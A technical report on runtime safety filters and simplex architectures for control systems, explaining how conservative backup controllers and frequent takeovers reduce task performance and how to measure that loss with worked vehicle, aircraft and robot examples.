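# Task performance lost to cautious backup controllers and frequent takeovers

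## How control is split and where performance can be lost

Split control uses two controllers to run a machine, one that pursues a goal and one that keeps the machine safe. The first is the task policy (a policy is a rule that turns the current state into an action). It may be a neural network, a complicated planner or a human pilot, and nobody has proved it safe. The second is the backup policy, which does something simple that engineers trust, such as braking, hovering or retreating. At each moment, a monitor checks the machine's state and the action the task policy proposes, and determines whether to allow that action. The monitor and its rule for replacing or correcting actions form a safety filter. A takeover is a period in which the backup policy has control.

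Such systems are already in service. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system that the jets had carried for less than two years, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That takeover interrupted nothing of value, but the same manoeuvre with no collision coming would have spoiled a training run or a mission, which is the kind of loss this report examines.

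### A vehicle, a barrier and three nested sets

For example, a vehicle drives along a straight road to a stop line 5 m short of a concrete barrier. It receives a reward for reaching the line and a small penalty for every second on the way. The return is the total over one drive, or episode, and in many problems later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The vehicle fails if it hits the barrier. The backup policy brakes to a stop. The brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s², but the backup uses only 4 m/s² to avoid throwing the load about. The filter's designers also added a 10 m buffer because they do not fully trust the distance sensor.

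A filter that waited until the vehicle was about to touch the barrier would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet violated a constraint but which no controller can stop from crashing. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that violate no constraint now can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. The filter therefore has to work with sets of states from which escape is still possible, and there are three such sets to distinguish.

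The largest safe set, also called the viability kernel or the maximal safe set, contains every state from which some controller can avoid failure forever. At speed v, the vehicle needs v²/16 metres to stop under full braking, so its state is in this set if it has at least that much road left.

Each backup policy has its own recoverable set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as recoverable if the backup policy, started there, avoids failure over a fixed horizon and ends that horizon in a known safe set. Here, the safe set contains the states in which the vehicle is stopped short of the barrier. The gentle backup brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs v²/8 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. From 20 m/s it takes five seconds to stop. A filter that simulates only three seconds ahead therefore cannot confirm that a state is recoverable at speeds above 12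 m/s, however far away the barrier is.

The certified set is what the filter actually accepts as safe. With the buffer, the vehicle needs v²/8 + 10 metres.

| Set | Road needed at speed v | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe set | v²/16 | 6.25 m | 25 m |
| Recoverable set | v²/8 | 12.5 m | 50 m |
| Certified set | v²/8 + 10 m | 22.5 m | 60 m |

Each set lies inside the one above it, and the gaps between them are conservatism, meaning safe states that the filter rejects. At 20 m/s the filter intervenes 35 m before it physically has to. Ten of those metres come from the buffer, and a better sensor might recover them. The other 25 come from choosing a gentle backup, so improving the sensor or the calculation will not recover them.

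All three sets shrink as speed rises. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect for a model car on a race track, where the largest safe set shrinks away from the track edges because a faster car needs more distance to stop or turn away. If the vehicle could swerve around the barrier, the largest safe set would grow, but the recoverable set of a backup that only brakes would not change.

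The nesting depends on two assumptions. The first is that the filter's model is correct, since a faulty monitor can accept states from which no action can save the vehicle. The second is that the filter relies on that particular backup. A filter that can choose among all available actions can certify states that the gentle brake could not handle, but if it is correct, it never certifies a state outside the largest safe set.

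### Switching fully to the backup

The simplest intervention is a switch that sends either the task policy's action or the backup's to the brakes and motor unchanged. This is the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade control software while a plant was running. Factories and defence systems were keeping outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop everything. In one of the paper's scenarios, a line manager blocks a proven process improvement because the last code change had taken the whole process down. Running several copies and taking a majority vote does not help, because upgrading a minority of the copies changes nothing and upgrading a majority with a bug brings the system down. Simplex instead pairs the new controller with a trusted one, and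 their outputs can differ as long as each meets the stated requirements. Sha and colleagues noted that safety checks around a new component may hurt performance, and proposed relaxing the checks as the risk of the component fell.

In current simplex architectures, the switching logic hands control to a verified backup whenever the system is about to leave the recoverable set (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025, *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*). In the usual test, as Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the filter predicts the state one time step ahead under the task policy's action. It then either checks whether that state lies in a precomputed set, or simulates the backup from that state and checks that the whole path is safe and ends at rest.

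For example, suppose the vehicle is moving at 12 m/s, 29 m from the barrier, and the task policy proposes to hold that speed for the next tenth of a second. That would leave 27.8 m, and braking would take 18 m, so the vehicle would stop 9.8 m from the barrier, inside the 10 m buffer. The filter therefore rejects the action, and the backup controller brakes.

The guarantee is proved by induction. The vehicle starts in a state from which the backup works. At each step, either the next state also has this property and the task policy may proceed, or the backup takes over from the current state, where it works by assumption. The argument does not depend on how the task policy was built. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. A fast but unverified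 program sorts a list, a verified routine checks the result, and a slow verified program sorts the list if the fast one fails or runs late. The slow program determines the minimum performance, which a faster verified program would raise.

A backup can restrict the task policy even on flights where it never takes over, so a count of takeovers does not capture all the lost performance. In Sha's other example, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller derived from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary one can keep it stable.

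Several later designs loosen or extend the original scheme. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) derives the switching condition from barrier certificates, which are mathematical proofs of invariance. Phan (2019) adapted the architecture to neural task policies. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that engineers verify the backup in advance. Hobbs and colleagues explain why this can work. The monitor checks each escape path that the backup proposes, and if no new path passes, the system follows the last one that did, so safety depends on the check rather than on the backup.

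A hard switch can cause chattering, in which control passes rapidly back and forth between the task policy and the backup controller. This happens when braking takes the vehicle clear of the boundary and the task policy then accelerates straight back to it. Chattering wears out actuators, and passengers dislike it.

### Correcting the action as little as possible

The alternative is to change the task policy's action only as far as safety requires. The standard tool is a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero on the boundary of the certified set and positive inside it. The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h can fall only at a limited rate, and that limit shrinks to zero at the boundary. At every control cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find, among the actions that satisfy this condition, the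 one closest to the task policy's.

For the vehicle, h can be the distance left after subtracting the braking distance and a 10 m buffer, so h = d − 10 − v²/8, where d is the distance to the barrier. If α(h) = h, with a coefficient of one per second, the condition limits acceleration to at most 4(h/v − 1) m/s². At 12 m/s and 40 m from the barrier, h is 12 m and the limit is zero, so the vehicle may hold its speed but not increase it. At the same speed, it must brake at 2 m/s² or more at 34 m. At 28 m, on the boundary, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and 4 m/s² is the braking the backup would apply.

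The barrier filter therefore corrects the vehicle smoothly but early. At 40 m, a switching filter would let the vehicle accelerate, since a tenth of a second of acceleration from there leaves it well inside the certified set, but the barrier filter blocks it. The barrier filter changes the action "as little as possible" at each instant, which does not guarantee a small delay over the whole drive. Kim and colleagues call the states in which the filter leaves the task policy's action unchanged the filter-inactive set, and this set can be much smaller than the certified set. Wang and colleagues describe the hard switch as the least restrictive option in principle, with chattering as its drawback. A steeper α brings the barrier filter closer to the hard switch, and a gentler α makes it smoother and more restrictive.

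Takeover counts can also miss performance lost to corrections. A barrier filter may never hand full control to a backup, so the vehicle can run late every day without a single logged takeover. Some designs mix the two approaches. Backup CBF, for example, uses a simulated backup to define the safe region but corrects actions instead of switching to the backup. The section on takeover tests covers it alongside two switching filters, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper.

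### The price of safety and the five causes of avoidable loss

Split control lets engineers replace the task policy without repeating the safety proof. In that sense, it lets designers avoid the usual trade-off between performance and safety, as Hobbs and colleagues say. The trade-off still applies when the system is running, because the filter determines where the task policy may go.

Some of the resulting loss is necessary to avoid failure. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 26 m from the barrier, and the task policy proposes to hold that speed. After another tenth of a second, the vehicle could no longer avoid a crash. Full braking at that point delays it by a few seconds, but that delay shouldn't count against the filter, because the vehicle would crash without it. Performance should be compared with the best behaviour that avoids failure, so recovery regret, the main measure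 in the next section, compares the backup's action with the best one available.

A takeover at 20 m/s and 55 m, by contrast, is unnecessary, because the task policy could have held its speed for another step and the vehicle would still have had ample room to stop. Unnecessary takeovers can reduce safety as well as performance. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them without its protection in real emergencies.

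Avoidable loss can enter in five places:

1. The certified set is too small, because the backup is weak or because the filter's estimate of the safe region falls short. Wang and colleagues note that valid barrier functions often certify less than the largest safe set. In the running example the 10 m buffer puts the stop line, 5 m from the barrier, out of reach altogether, so the vehicle never completes its task at any speed.

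2. The takeover test fires too early. Kim and colleagues point out that many filters judge safety along the path the backup would take, when the task policy's own path may be perfectly safe. A vehicle in a clear lane can lose control to its backup because the backup's planned swerve would hit a car in the next lane.

3. A learned monitor confuses safe with unsafe. Engineers who train a monitor on data, for want of a usable model, get one that rates some harmless states as dangerous. (The opposite error costs safety.)

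4. The backup ignores the task or keeps control too long. Braking to a standstill throws away progress that a small detour would have kept, and some filters hold on to control until a timer runs out or a human operator releases it.

5. The task policy has not learned to work within the limits. A policy trained without the filter may rush at the boundary and trigger the brakes on every run, where one that had learned the limit would ease off beforehand and lose less time.

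## How to measure the loss

Before fixing any of these five causes, an engineer has to know how much the filter reduces performance. The measured loss depends on the baseline, which can be the task policy running without a filter, the best policy that never fails, or the best policy that stays inside the certified set.

### Choosing the comparison

The unfiltered task policy is the easiest to run. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) uses it to bound the cost of filtering in advance. If J(π) is the expected return of the task policy and J(π̃) is the return of the same policy behind the filter, then

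J(π̃) ≥ J(π) − √2 · γ · ε · √δ / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. ε is the most that any single action can raise or lower the expected return, relative to the task policy's normal behavior. δ is the limit on how far the filter may shift the policy's distribution over actions, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it permits a loss of about 1,400, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 if each step's reward is between 0 and 1. The bound gives no finite limit for a hard switch to a fixed braking command if the task policy draws its actions from a continuous range, because the policy has zero probability of picking exactly that command, which makes the divergence infinite.

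A more basic problem is that J(π) may count unsafe episodes as successes. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports tests of a shield for robots that run on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn images and written instructions into movements. The robots completed 62.93% of their tasks without the shield and 61.38% with it, but the share of episodes that ended in success without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. More than half of the unshielded successes had therefore involved a collision. The unfiltered policy can also be too low a standard. In a simulator that ends the episode at the first crash, a reckless policy collects little reward, so almost any filter looks like an improvement.

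The best policy that never fails avoids both problems. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the policy with the highest expected return among those that avoid failure at every step with probability 1. Such a policy may take an action only if every state that could follow lies in the largest safe set. The paper calls a filter perfect if it changes every action that breaks this rule and no others, so a perfect filter never changes the actions of the best safe policy.

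Real filters use a smaller set, so the third comparison is the best policy confined to the certified set. It is defined the same way, with the certified set in place of the largest safe set. Its performance is the best achievable without changing what the filter certifies.

### Splitting the loss into two gaps

These two reference policies divide the loss:

J(best safe) − J(observed) = [J(best safe) − J(best certified)] + [J(best certified) − J(observed)]

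Suppose the best safe policy would earn 100 points, the best policy within the certified set would earn 88, and the filtered system actually earns 70. The total loss is 30 points. Recovering 12 of them requires enlarging the certified set, with a stronger backup or a better estimate of the safe region. The other 18 can be recovered within the present set through better switching, a backup that does more for the task, or further training of the task policy. If the unfiltered task policy earned 75 because it often crashed, an engineer who used it as the baseline would report a loss of only 5 points.

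In the barrier example, the stop line lies inside the buffer, so the whole reward for reaching it counts toward the first gap, and training cannot recover it. The loss from a barrier filter's early slowing counts toward the second gap, because a hard switch with the same certified set would let the vehicle go faster for longer.

Neither gap can be negative if the filter is correct and the system stays inside the certified set. A negative measurement usually means that a reference policy was poorly optimised or that the supposedly safe system was failing.

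Getting the two reference values is the hard part. For a vehicle with a position and a speed, dynamic programming on a grid gives both almost exactly. Oh and colleagues say this method works up to about six continuous state dimensions, and describe the best safe policy as an oracle that no practical algorithm can realise. On larger problems, an engineer has to use the best policy found so far, which can only understate the total loss.

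Comparing a shielded controller with a strong alternative can reveal lost performance. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares shielding with a method that repairs a controller and its safety proof once for each new obstacle. In one obstacle layout, the repaired controller succeeded in all 200 runs with an average reward of 54.59, while the shielded controller succeeded in 97% and averaged 51.30. Because a reward of 54.59 was achievable with no observed failures, the shielded controller lost at least about 6%. Its repeated checks and interventions also brought total computing time to 573.2 seconds, compared with 95.7 seconds for the repaired controller.

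The middle value needs particular care. If the best certified policy could earn 88 but the engineer's reference policy earns only 80 because it trained too briefly, the first gap appears to be 20 points instead of 12, and the second 10 instead of 18. The team would then work on enlarging the set when more training would help more.

### What the usual metrics leave out

Returns for the two reference policies are expensive to obtain, so most evaluations rely on simpler quantities.

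| Metric | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time under the task policy | Control steps on which the task policy's action goes through unchanged | Whether those steps made progress |
| Takeovers per episode | Separate periods of backup control | Their length and cost, and any smaller corrections |
| Share of safe actions refused | Harmless proposals that the filter rejects | Whether the task needed those actions |
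| Filter-inactive set | States in which the filter changes nothing | How often the system visits them |
| Task success | Episodes that reach the goal | Time taken, and failures on the way |
| Completion time | Time from start to goal | Episodes that never get there |

Figures for the share of time under intervention may not be comparable across papers. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, defines the intervention rate as the fraction of time steps on which an intervention is active, averaged over episodes. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) instead counts the states visited by the shielded system where the task policy proposes an action outside the safe range. If a backup keeps control for ten seconds after one unsafe proposal, the survey's definition counts all ten seconds, while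 the other counts only the moments when the task policy still proposes an unsafe action. Both rates also depend on where the filter has led the system. For example, if a vehicle has stopped at the edge of its certified set and the task policy keeps pressing the accelerator, every step until the episode ends counts as an intervention.

A large share of time under the task policy doesn't guarantee progress. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, a robot with one filter ran on its task policy for 55.3% of the time in a hallway with a moving obstacle. It never reached the goal, because it retreated to a side pocket whenever the obstacle approached. On a simulated highway, a car with another filter ran on its task policy for a similar share of the time, 60.8%, and completed the drive.

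The share of safe actions refused measures conservatism more directly, but a filter can lower it by also accepting more dangerous actions. Comparisons are therefore fair only between filters with the same miss rate, the share of unsafe actions accepted. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) compared learned filters in a maze this way in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. The result also depends on how actions are labelled. An action is commonly labelled safe if the backup can still recover after it. If the vehicle is 51 m from the barrier and holds its speed of 20 m/s for a tenth of a second, it has 49 m left, which is one metre too little for the gentle backup but almost twice what full braking needs. The action would be labelled unsafe, so the metric would record no conservatism when the filter refuses it.

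Filter-inactive sets should be compared using the same task policy with both filters. If the task policy holds the vehicle at 12 m/s when it is 34 m from the barrier, the barrier filter corrects it and the hard switch doesn't. If a different task policy already brakes at 2 m/s² there, neither filter intervenes, so the comparison shows no difference between them at that point.

Completion times are hard to compare when some runs don't finish. Suppose one filter completes all ten runs in 30 seconds each, while another completes the six easy ones in 22 seconds each and strands the vehicle in the other four. The second filter looks faster if the average includes only completed runs, but its average rises to 37.2 seconds if each unfinished run counts as the 60-second time limit.

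### Recovery regret

None of these metrics puts a price on what the backup does. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced recovery regret for this purpose:

RR = E[ 1(backup acts in s) × (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, backup action)) ]

The first factor is 1 in states where the backup acts and 0 elsewhere. V\*(s) is the highest expected return from state s. Q\*(s, backup action) is the expected return from taking the backup's action once and behaving optimally from then on. The difference is the expected return lost by taking that single action. The expectation E is over the states that the filtered system visits, and a visit after t steps has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so earlier visits count more. V\* and Q\* should both refer to policies that never fail, so that the measure excludes necessary losses. Otherwise it would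 count a loss when the backup avoids a crash that would have led to a higher return.

Because of the weights, recovery regret is an average per step. To turn it into a loss of total return, divide by 1 − γ. This follows from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002 and *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) restates. Applied to a filtered system, the lemma gives

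J(best safe) − J(observed) = E[ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, executed action) ] / (1 − γ)

Every executed action comes from either the backup or the task policy (a filter that corrects actions would add a third group). Recovery regret is the part of the expectation that comes from the backup. Suppose the backup acts in 20% of the weighted visits and loses 0.5 points on average per action. Recovery regret is then 0.1, which amounts to 10 points of return with γ = 0.99. If the total loss is 30 points, as in the earlier example, the other 20 come from the task policy's actions.

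Recovery regret divides the loss by which controller was acting, whereas the gaps of 12 and 18 points divide it by whether the certified set forces it. After training, a vehicle may have learned to brake by itself before reaching the buffer. It then triggers no takeovers, so its recovery regret is zero, but it still stops short of the line and incurs the full loss in the first gap.

Outside small problems, nobody knows V\* and Q\* exactly. If the simulator can restore a saved state, an engineer can estimate the difference between them by branching at each takeover. One branch executes the backup's action and then hands over to the best safe planner available, and the other gives that planner control immediately. The engineer can also restore the saved state and let the task policy's action go ahead. If some emergency controller can still keep the system safe, the takeover was unnecessary.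 If that controller fails, the takeover may still have been unnecessary, since a better controller might have succeeded.

### A throughput calculation

For a robot that repeats the same kind of work all day, a simpler calculation is often enough. Suppose the robot advances at 1 m/s under its task policy. The backup controls it 30% of the time and moves it backward at 0.2 m/s. The robot switches controllers twice a minute, once into the backup and once out of it, and loses 3 m of progress each time as it slows down and speeds up again.

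In one minute, the task policy has control for 42 seconds and covers 42 m. The backup has control for 18 seconds and loses 3.6 m of that progress. Switching between them loses another 6 m. That leaves 32.4 m, compared with 60 m for a robot that could safely run on its task policy throughout. The task policy is in control 70% of the time, but the robot achieves only 54% of the possible throughput.

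Of the 27.6 m lost, 18 m is progress that the robot would have made during the takeover. These figures help in comparing repairs:

| Change | Metres per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 32.4 |
| Backup holds position instead of retreating | 36.0 |
| Backup controls the robot 15% of the time, same number of switches | 43.2 |
| Backup keeps moving towards the goal at 0.5 m/s | 45.0 |
| Backup controls the robot 10% of the time, but with ten switches a minute | 22.8 |

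The last row shows chattering. The backup is in control for a third as long as before, but the robot covers less ground.

The 60 m reference has to come from a policy that is safe at that speed. If the robot can run at 1 m/s only by risking collisions, part of the 27.6 m was never safely available. An engineer can also underestimate the loss by measuring speed only in filtered runs. A task policy that has become cautious in response to the filter may move at 0.8 m/s, and the engineer will take that speed as normal.

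### Why takeover counts mislead

Returns can differ even when the number of interventions is about the same. In obstacle tests by Banerjee and colleagues, standard model predictive shielding intervened about 144 times per episode with each of two kinds of robot, but the return was −1.3 for one and 6.3 for the other.

A high count can also reflect a limit that the task policy uses on purpose. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) presents a method called MINT and tests it on a type 1 diabetes task, with the same shield around every method. MINT had the highest total shield rate, 0.812, but only 0.137 came from the part of the shield that enforces the treatment budget, compared with 0.506 and 0.591 for two alternatives. The remaining 0.675 came from a cap on the lingering effect of earlier treatment, which the paper says MINT reaches by design.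 This explanation favours the paper's own method, but breaking the rate down by cause is good practice whichever method does best.

The clearest example comes from shared control, where a human and an automatic system steer together. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) simulated an F-16 following a moving pitch target. The aircraft receives the sum of the pilot's command and the automation's. The pilot is a mathematical model that reacts to tracking error with some anticipation and delay. The filter acts only on the automation and can reduce its command to zero, which leaves the pilot flying alone. In this report's terms, the automation is the task policy and the unassisted pilot is the backup.

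The filter simulates a copy of the pilot and aircraft without automation alongside the real flight. It keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated aircraft's trajectory and the real pilot's workload within a band around the simulated pilot's. Workload here is the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. The filter picks whichever command within these limits is closest to the one the automation proposed. An earlier design by the same researchers computed its limits from the assisted flight, so a fault that gradually pulled the aircraft off course shifted the limits with it.

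The automation came on after ten seconds. In the healthy scenario it imitated the pilot. In the four fault scenarios its command drifted steadily, froze at 0.6 radians, reversed sign, or grew 35-fold, which was enough to destabilise the aircraft. Uzun and Yildiz compared the root-mean-square tracking error with that of the pilot alone, 0.0613 radians (about 3.5 degrees). They counted the filter as active whenever its output differed from the automation's command.

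| Automation | Error without filter | Error with filter | Time filter was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Drifting | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Frozen | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
| Sign reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

In the fault scenarios, the filter was active 67–100% of the time, and tracking error stayed within 14% of the pilot-only baseline. The worst deterioration was 11.1%, and with the amplified automation the pilot did better than alone. Tracking would have been worse in every fault scenario without the filter. The filter made tracking worse only when the automation was healthy, which was also when it was least active. In that scenario, it removed more than half of the improvement the automation would have delivered.

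Some of that performance loss was deliberate, because Uzun and Yildiz want to keep the pilot busy enough to stay aware of the situation. They also used a linear aircraft model, one target signal and no human pilots, so the percentages may not carry over to real flight. The mismatch between activity and performance loss doesn't depend on those details. An intervention lowers performance little when it replaces a bad action and a lot when it replaces a good one, but both count as one intervention.

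### A checklist for a fair comparison

- **Use the same starts.** Give every filter the same task policy, starting states, goals and obstacles, and compare the results run by run. Mootz and colleagues did this in their maze and also left out of the success rate any episode whose goal the block had cut off. If the study retrains the task policy behind each filter, give every version the same training budget.

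- **Compare at the same failure rate.** Adjust each filter's threshold until the failure rates match, or report results across a range of thresholds. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, a rival filter had a task success of 65.17% against the shield's 61.38%, but it collided in 48.96% of episodes against 27.27%. Small samples can't establish that two failure rates match. Zero failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

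- **Run several seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in training and testing, and a single lucky one can reverse a ranking. Oh and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and reported the mean and standard error. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the filter is free. The small drop in task success in the vision-language-action tests was not significant, but the data could not rule out a loss of more than three percentage points either.

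- **Count failures separately from return.** If a crash costs 50 points and happens in 2% of runs, it lowers the average return by a single point, which a slightly faster policy can win back. Oh and colleagues logged safety violations and returns as separate results, so a reader can see whether a method earned its return by failing more often.

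## Safe-set estimates that are too small

The first of the five causes of avoidable loss is a certified set that is too small. Neither a better takeover test nor more training can make up for this.

### What caution costs in speed

Suppose the vehicle now drives in fog and can always see 20 m of clear road ahead. The filter has to keep it slow enough to stop within that distance. After an obstacle appears, the vehicle travels at its old speed v until the brakes take hold, and then needs v²/(2b) metres to stop at a deceleration of b. The highest permitted speed therefore satisfies

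v²/(2b) + v × delay = clear distance

With a delay of 0.5 s and b = 8 m/s², this becomes v² + 8v = 320, which gives 14.3 m/s. The table repeats the calculation for more cautious filters. The vehicle may not use the road within the safety margin, so a 5 m margin leaves 15 m.

| Braking | Delay | Margin | Permitted speed | Time per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | none | 14.3 m/s | 70 s |
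| 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | none | 10.8 m/s | 93 s |
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 5 m | 9.1 m/s | 109 s |
| 4 m/s² | 0.25 s | 5 m | 10.0 m/s | 100 s |
| 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 5 m | 12.0 m/s | 83 s |

With the most cautious filter, in the third row, the trip takes over 50% longer than with the first. Harder braking would save the most time, followed by removing the margin and then by halving the delay. These savings can't simply be added together, because removing the margin saves less time once the brakes are strong. An engineer should therefore recalculate after each change.

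### What shrinks the set, and how to tell

**A weak backup.** The drop from 14.3 to 10.8 m/s occurs because the backup uses only half the available braking force. An engineer can test whether a backup is too weak by restoring states the filter refused in a simulator, then running both the backup and the strongest available emergency controller from each one. If only the emergency controller avoids failure, the backup is too weak and needs more braking force or another maneuver, such as swerving. If the backup also succeeds, the filter has underestimated what the backup can do, for one of the four reasons below.

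**A short prediction horizon.** Many filters start from a small region that engineers have proved safe in advance. Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, note that the backup may be able to protect a much larger region. Their filter lets the system leave the proven region if the backup is certain to bring it back within a fixed time. A longer time limit admits more states but requires a longer prediction.

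In the fog, the gentle backup needs 0.5 + v/4 seconds to stop, including the delay. With a two-second horizon, the filter can confirm a stop only from 6 m/s or less, and at 6 m/s a kilometre takes 167 seconds. A three-second horizon permits 10 m/s. At 3.2 seconds the permitted speed reaches 10.8 m/s, and a longer horizon doesn't raise it further because the length of visible road becomes the limit. Doubling the horizon and rechecking the refused states shows whether the original horizon was too short. If the filter now accepts many of those states, it was.

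**Worst-case disturbance bounds.** A disturbance is anything outside the controller's command that pushes the system, such as wind or a slope. Abate and Coogan require their safety condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. If a slope can push the vehicle forward at up to 1 m/s², the backup's 4 m/s² of braking counts as only 3 m/s², and the permitted speed in the fog falls from 10.8 to 9.6 m/s, even on level ground.

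To check the bound, an engineer can log the difference between predicted and measured acceleration and compare it with the assumed range. If the difference never comes near the limit, the bound is probably loose, although a month of data from calm weather is little evidence of how large the difference gets in storms. Using separate bounds for different places or conditions often helps more than shrinking a single bound. For example, a vehicle with a map of road slopes needs the full allowance only on hills.

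**Margins for sensing error and delay.** The 5 m margin covers errors in the distance sensor. The delay is the time needed to sense, compute and build up brake pressure, and at 9.1 m/s the vehicle travels another 4.6 m in that time. Engineers can measure the error by comparing the sensor's readings with a surveyed distance, and the delay by timing the interval between an obstacle's appearance and the start of braking. If they measured the stopping distance from the moment the obstacle appeared, it already includes the delay, and they should not add it again. A better sensor or a faster computer permits a smaller allowance. The section on safety margins covers how large the allowance should be.

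**Over-approximation in formal verification.** Verification tools usually cannot compute exactly which states a machine may reach, so they compute a larger set that certainly contains them. If this larger set touches an obstacle, the tool cannot certify the starting state as safe, even if the real machine would stop in time.

Suppose a tool divides time into half-second steps and assumes the highest speed in each step lasts the whole step. For gentle braking from 10 m/s, it adds up the distance covered in half a second at each of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 m/s and gets 15 m, but the true distance is 12.5 m. In the fog, this would lower the permitted speed from 10.8 to 10.0 m/s. With steps of a tenth of a second, the permitted speed would be 10.6 m/s.

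Yang and colleagues explain that the looseness tends to grow the further ahead a tool predicts, and that it is usually worse for nonlinear systems. Over an unlimited horizon, the computed set may never converge, in which case the tool proves nothing. They therefore compute reachable states only up to the monitor's next decision and use a barrier certificate for everything after that. Precomputing the reachable states for whole blocks of the state space would save computing time, but they warn that it can make the switch much too cautious.

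An engineer can check for over-approximation by simulating the backup many times from a refused state, with different disturbances. If the backup always stops with room to spare, the state is a good candidate for a finer proof. The simulations can't replace the proof, because they may miss a disturbance that causes a crash.

### Proofs on demand

Verifying every state finely wastes most of the effort because the task policy visits only some of them. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp et al., 2023) proposes verifying states as the task policy tries to enter them. It divides the recoverable set into a known part, where the tool has proved that the backup can recover, and an unknown part, where the backup can also recover but no proof exists yet. Proving recoverability is enough to end takeovers in the unknown part.

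If the task policy's action can lead only to the known part of the safe set, it goes ahead. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the set of predicted next states slightly in every direction, so that one proof also covers neighbouring states, and predicts where the backup would take the system from there. The proof succeeds if every path avoids failure and either enters the known part or settles into a new set that the backup never leaves. The tool then adds these states to the known part, and the task policy keeps control. If the proof fails, the backup acts. On a slow computer, the backup can act first while the tool attempts the proof in the background, and the task policy can use the result on a later visit.

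The 2025 journal version by Maderbacher and colleagues adds a way to repair the backup. In its introductory example, a controller moves a number x up or down and must keep it between −3 and 8, while the task policy wants x as high as possible. The first proof covers −1 to 2. When the task policy tries to reach 4, a proof on demand shows that the existing backup is safe there too, which extends the range to 4. At 6 the proof fails because the backup has no instruction to turn around there and would let x keep rising. The tool then searches for a short sequence of commands to fix this, finds that two "down" commands lead back to 4, and adds them to the backup. A second repair extends the range to 8.

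The first benchmark has two connected water tanks. Neither may fill beyond 0.8 m, and if the second falls below 0.12 m, the controller must refill it to 0.3 m within 30 time units. Maderbacher and colleagues ran three task policies for 500 control cycles each and averaged the results over 200 random starting states. New proofs were generally needed less often over time. With a policy that kept the inflow open, they soon stopped being needed at all, but the backup still had to close the valve repeatedly to prevent an overflow. Enlarging the certified set could not have removed those takeovers, because the policy kept outputting unsafe actions.

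The second benchmark is a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The car must stay on the track and leave the kerbs within two time units of entering them. The backup controller steers to the centre line, turns parallel to the road and stops. The task policy follows either points in the middle of the road or an optimised racing line. The racing line needs more proofs because it runs much closer to the edge. Most proofs took place on the first lap, but later laps still needed about 40 each because the car never returned to exactly the same position.

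Maderbacher and colleagues also varied how far the tool enlarged the predicted states before each proof. These runs lasted 15,000 cycles, or 7.5 laps, and started without a verified region.

| Enlargement | Backup interventions | Successful proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

Larger enlargements require fewer proofs, since each proof covers more states, but more attempts fail because the enlarged set is more likely to include an unsafe state. The switch selects a controller at every cycle, so if each intervention counts as one cycle, the task policy was in control 99.2% of the time with the smallest enlargement and 98.2% with the largest.

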